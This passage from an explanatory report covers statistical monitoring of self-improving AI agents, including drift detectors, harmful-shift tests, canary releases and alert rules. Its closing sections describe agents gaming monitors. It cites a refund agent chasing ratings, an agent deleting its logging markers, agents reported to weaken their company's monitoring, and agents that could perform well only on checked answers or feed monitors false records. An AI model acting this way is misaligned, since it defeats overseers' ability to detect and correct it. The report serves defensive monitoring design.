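| 10,000 | 310 | 215 |

DDM averages over the whole record, so a long period of good results dilutes the bad ones. ADWIN can split its window at the moment of change, so a long record slightly helps it detect the change.

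### False alarms and delays in recent benchmarks

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran both detectors on an artificial data stream in which the rule to be learned changed gradually. They repeated the test with three learning models: Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive version of the tree, which replaces outdated branches. The intervals and delays are counted in examples.

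| Detector | Learning model | Average interval between false alarms | Average delay | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| DDM | Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| DDM | Adaptive tree | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |
| ADWIN | Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| ADWIN | Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| ADWIN | Adaptive tree | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |

DDM's average delay of 358 examples with the adaptive tree counts only the changes it caught, so it makes DDM look better than it is. On the same data, DDM's interval between false alarms was about 170 times longer with Naive Bayes than with the Hoeffding tree. This kind of detector measures only how the model reacts to a change. The adaptive tree partly repairs itself, which probably leaves a smaller rise in errors to detect. A self-improving system could mask a change in its data in the same way.

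Benchmarks also give conflicting results on which detector raises fewer false alarms and which reacts faster. Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, using a simple standard model instead of the three above. ADWIN caught changes most reliably but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised fewer and reacted more slowly. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) found the reverse with another learning model. At default settings, DDM had a false-alarm rate of 65% and ADWIN 18%. DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs in which nothing changed. But ADWIN missed 60% of the changes on one type of stream, and its delays ranged from 56 to 5,320 examples, compared with 21 to 660 for DDM. These percentages are rough because Oda used only ten runs per type of stream. Even so, an operator would be unwise to rely on a published ranking without testing the detectors on the system they will monitor.

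### From change to harm

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on drift detectors focuses on whether a change occurred and usually assumes that retraining the model is the right response. Oda tested that assumption. On two types of stream where the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed, retraining raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% and from 60.4% to 86.2%. Where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

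A stopping rule based on any change would be even more wasteful in a self-improving system, where every useful update changes something. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that ignores harmless changes. The designer first chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad each result is, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. The risk is the expected loss. The test then has four steps:

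1. Before release, the software measures the model's losses on a labelled sample and calculates an upper confidence bound *U* on the original risk.
2. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable rise in risk.
3. After release, the software keeps updating a lower confidence bound *L* on the average risk since release.
4. It raises an alarm if *L* > *U* + ε.

Using an upper bound for the old risk and a lower bound for the new one prevents the software from mistaking a lucky start or an unlucky week for a real decline. Suppose that *U* is 7% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the alarm level is 12%. In this invented example, the observed error rate is above that level from the beginning, but the alarm has to wait for enough evidence:

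| Results since release | Observed error rate | Lower bound *L* | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 10% | No |
| 500 | 16% | 11% | No |
| 1,000 | 16% | 12.5% | Yes |

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the software can check it after every result. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the model stays in use. This guarantee holds no matter how the data change, even if they keep drifting after release.

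Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a neural network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits. They gave it distorted images in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10%. Moving the digits consistently triggered the alarm, while several other distortions did not. Moving a digit arguably looks like the least damaging of these distortions to a person, so an operator judging by eye could easily have worried about the wrong ones. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. Only the thickest fog consistently caused harm by their measure, but a test for any change in the images could have raised alarms at the lighter levels too.

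The test has a weakness similar to DDM's, because it averages the risk over the whole period since release. If a model has a 5% error rate for 10,000 results and then starts to fail 20% of the time, its average error rate does not exceed 10% until another 5,000 results arrive. If the change came after only 1,000 results, this would take another 500. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, as in Lorden's proof, but this makes some false alarms inevitable in a long run.

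### Monitoring with few labels or none

Both DDM and the harmful-shift test need correct labels, which operators often don't have. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that identifies skin lesions. If the diagnoses were already available, the model would be unnecessary. Labels may also arrive late. In Oda's experiments with a different monitor, which detected both a change and its type, delaying the labels by 1,000 examples delayed the detection of real drift by exactly 1,000 examples.

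Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing answers with estimates:

1. They train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input.
2. Using labelled data from before release, they choose a cutoff for the predicted error, so that most of the inputs above it really do have large errors.
3. After release, they track the share of inputs above the cutoff and raise an alarm when it has risen by more than the tolerance, after allowing for uncertainty.

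The second model must usually be able to tell large errors from small ones, but it doesn't have to predict their exact size. The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of inputs the second model wrongly puts above the cutoff is no higher in service than it was before release. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold exactly.

They compared their method with a simpler one that averages the predicted errors. On four datasets with thousands of artificial shifts, their method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They defined harm slightly differently for the two methods, so the comparison is not exact. In a more realistic test on US census data, they trained a model on each state's data from 2014 and applied it to the other states and to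 later years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

A small number of labels makes the assumption unnecessary. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many that another model supplies:

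estimated risk = risk on unlabelled data, according to the other model + correction

The software calculates the correction by comparing the labelling model's verdicts with human labels on the labelled examples. Suppose the model marks 12% of the unlabelled answers as wrong. On the labelled answers, it marks 10% as wrong, but people mark 14%. The correction is 4 percentage points, so the estimated risk is 16%. A poor labelling model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

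In their experiments, each step supplied one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | Risk exceeds the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Answering questions that become harder | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The extra labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the image test and 12% in the question-answering test, where the monitored system was a small language model. A better labelling model shortened the delay more. With GPT-4.1, the alarm on the harder questions came at step 450, compared with step 509 for the weakest model tested. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the image test. The default setting allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make these delays longer.

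### Why harm is a better test for self-improving systems, and what it misses

A test for increased risk lets an agent rewrite its code, change its style or adopt new tools, as long as its losses stay within the tolerance. Because the baseline is the original model's risk, a series of small declines can't escape detection by shifting the baseline. The test can still miss the loss of an earlier gain, so the designer also needs to compare the agent with its best version so far.

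The guarantee also needs some adjustment, because Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor one fixed model and assume that its results are independent. An agent that learns from its results breaks both conditions. Some confidence sequences tolerate this kind of dependence, but the bound then applies to the average expected loss of the versions that ran, so a good early version could offset a bad later one. Starting a new test for each version avoids this but causes more false alarms.

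Methods that use fewer labels are riskier when the system can adapt. Amoukou and colleagues' second model learned to recognise the mistakes of an earlier version, so it may miss new kinds of mistakes made by a later one. These would not raise the share of inputs above the cutoff, and the monitor would miss the failure. Zhang and colleagues' correction is more reliable because it uses current labels, but only if the labelled cases are representative. If an agent could tell which answers people would check, it could do well on those and badly on the rest.

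Any such test detects only the harms that its loss measures. In Shao and colleagues' study, a customer-service agent learned that refunds earn high ratings. If the loss had been based on customer ratings, the agent's risk would have appeared to fall as it gave away more money. Designers can run several tests side by side, such as tests for accuracy, refusals and spending, but they have to think of each harm in advance.

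Rare disasters also barely change an average. If an agent deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 actions, its error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, far below any tolerance in these experiments. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the strength of monitoring on the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and how much the agent's design allows it to do. Financial transfers, deletions and messages are hard to undo, so a check before each one is more useful than a statistical alarm afterwards.

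### Staged release, rollback and alert rules

An operator can limit the harm from an undetected failure by releasing each new version gradually. In a canary deployment, named after the birds that miners once carried to detect gas, the new version receives only a small share of requests at first. A typical release has four steps:

1. The operator tests the new version offline, on stored tasks.
2. The software sends perhaps 1% of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one.
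3. It compares the two versions' errors, response times and other measurements over the same period.
4. If the new version does well enough, its share increases in stages. If an alert rule is triggered, automatic rollback sends all requests back to the old version.

Unlike a drift detector, the comparison in step 3 can help show whether a falling score comes from the new version or from new data. During a canary release, both versions receive the same kind of requests at the same time, so harder requests should affect both. If only the new version gets worse, the update is probably the cause.

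A canary release catches a large increase in the failure rate after few extra failures, but takes much longer to catch a small one. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, the old version fails on 2% of them, and the new version receives 1% of the traffic. If the new version fails on 4%, it will produce about 40 failures on the first day instead of 20, a difference of 4.5 standard deviations. The operator can stop the release after about 20 extra failures, whereas a full release would have caused 2,000. If the new version fails on 2.2%, it typically takes about 44,000 requests, or 44 days at this level of traffic, to reach a difference of three standard deviations. An operator who expands the release after one day would almost certainly miss the increase.

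Some failures also take time to develop. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent seemed stable for 50 rounds before it became unsafe, so a shorter canary stage would have missed the problem. Rollback restores the old code, but it can't recall a message or recover a payment, and false memories saved by the new version may remain. The old version also has to be safe under current conditions, which is why the trials of validated rollback retested archived versions before using them.

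Alert rules usually combine a measurement, a threshold and a duration, such as an error rate above 3% for 15 minutes. The duration removes many false alarms. Suppose the software takes a reading every five minutes and chance alone pushes 5% of readings over the threshold. An alert after every high reading would cause about 14 false alarms a day. Requiring three high readings in a row would reduce this to about one a month if the readings were independent, but would delay a true alarm by at least ten minutes. The actual reduction would be smaller, because successive readings tend to rise and fall together. For an agent that can delete files, ten minutes may be too long, and the operator might prefer a rule that suspends the agent after one serious error.

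### Alarm fatigue

False alarms waste time and can make people ignore real ones. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Patient monitors can sound so often that nurses respond slowly or miss an emergency.

Most of a drift detector's alarms can be false. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* added artificial drift to seven real datasets. When the drift was gradual, only 4–8% of DDM's alarms and 3–10% of ADWIN's were correct, depending on the type of drift, even after the researchers had tuned the detectors on other datasets. Each stream contained only one change, which left plenty of time for false alarms, but real failures may be just as rare. Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change, yet at most 8% of its alarms were correct. The paper warns that false alarms lead to needless retraining and undermine trust in the monitor. Partnership on AI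 similarly warns that poorly calibrated monitoring of agents could overwhelm operators.

The benchmark supports the claim that most alarms can be false, but it had no human operators, so it can't show how quickly people would stop responding. The drop in responses would not have to be large to change which monitor is better. Suppose a sensitive monitor detects 90% of failures, but its false alarms are so frequent that operators act on only 40% of its alarms. They would stop 36% of failures. If they acted on 90% of the alarms from a stricter monitor that detects only 60% of failures, they would stop 54%.

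Automatic halts work even when nobody is watching, but people still decide whether to keep the rule that triggers them. If most halts are false alarms, engineers may raise the threshold or begin restarting the system without investigating. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that early drift detectors could tolerate frequent false alarms because each one triggered only an automatic update that needed little compute. Modern models are expensive to retrain, so operators need to choose the false-alarm rate deliberately. They can also have a weak signal trigger an extra automatic test and alert a person only if that test fails.

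### Applying this to systems that change themselves

*AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that agents be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime." An agent that changes itself in service gets faster feedback, but the feedback is noisy, and a bad automatic update can reach every copy at once. AWS advises operators to collect feedback on whether each action worked, whether the agent completed the task, and whether the user got what they wanted. When regular tests show a decline, the operator should look for better prompts offline, compare them on benchmarks and release the best one gradually.

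AWS gives no experimental results for this advice, but staged release depends on it. If an agent keeps rewriting its memory while it handles requests, the version that reaches everyone differs from the one that passed the 1% stage. Freezing each version during its release makes the comparison meaningful. It need not slow the search much, because the proposer can keep working offline. AIDE² accepted few of its rewrites, and an operator could combine several accepted ones into one release.

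Offline tests also have limits. AWS suggests comparing an agent's behaviour with "golden-path" examples, which record how a task should go. An agent that found a better method might fail this comparison, causing a false halt, so the examples should specify the required result and leave the method open where possible. Offline tests can also become outdated, as they did in the experiments where new permission rules made once-correct programs unsafe. Some failures, like the refund agent's, come from feedback that an agent receives only after deployment. Neither offline testing nor gradual release is enough alone, because offline tests can miss failures that occur with real users, and gradual release exposes some users to those failures.

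The older methods assume that the monitored model does not interfere with the monitor. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring, so a system should not be able to edit its monitor or the monitor's data and alert rules. The agent that deleted its logging markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment shows why the data need as much protection as the rules. AWS also recommends an alarm for breakdowns in feedback collection. Such an alarm would catch an agent that cut off the monitor's data entirely, but not one that replaced the data with plausible false records.
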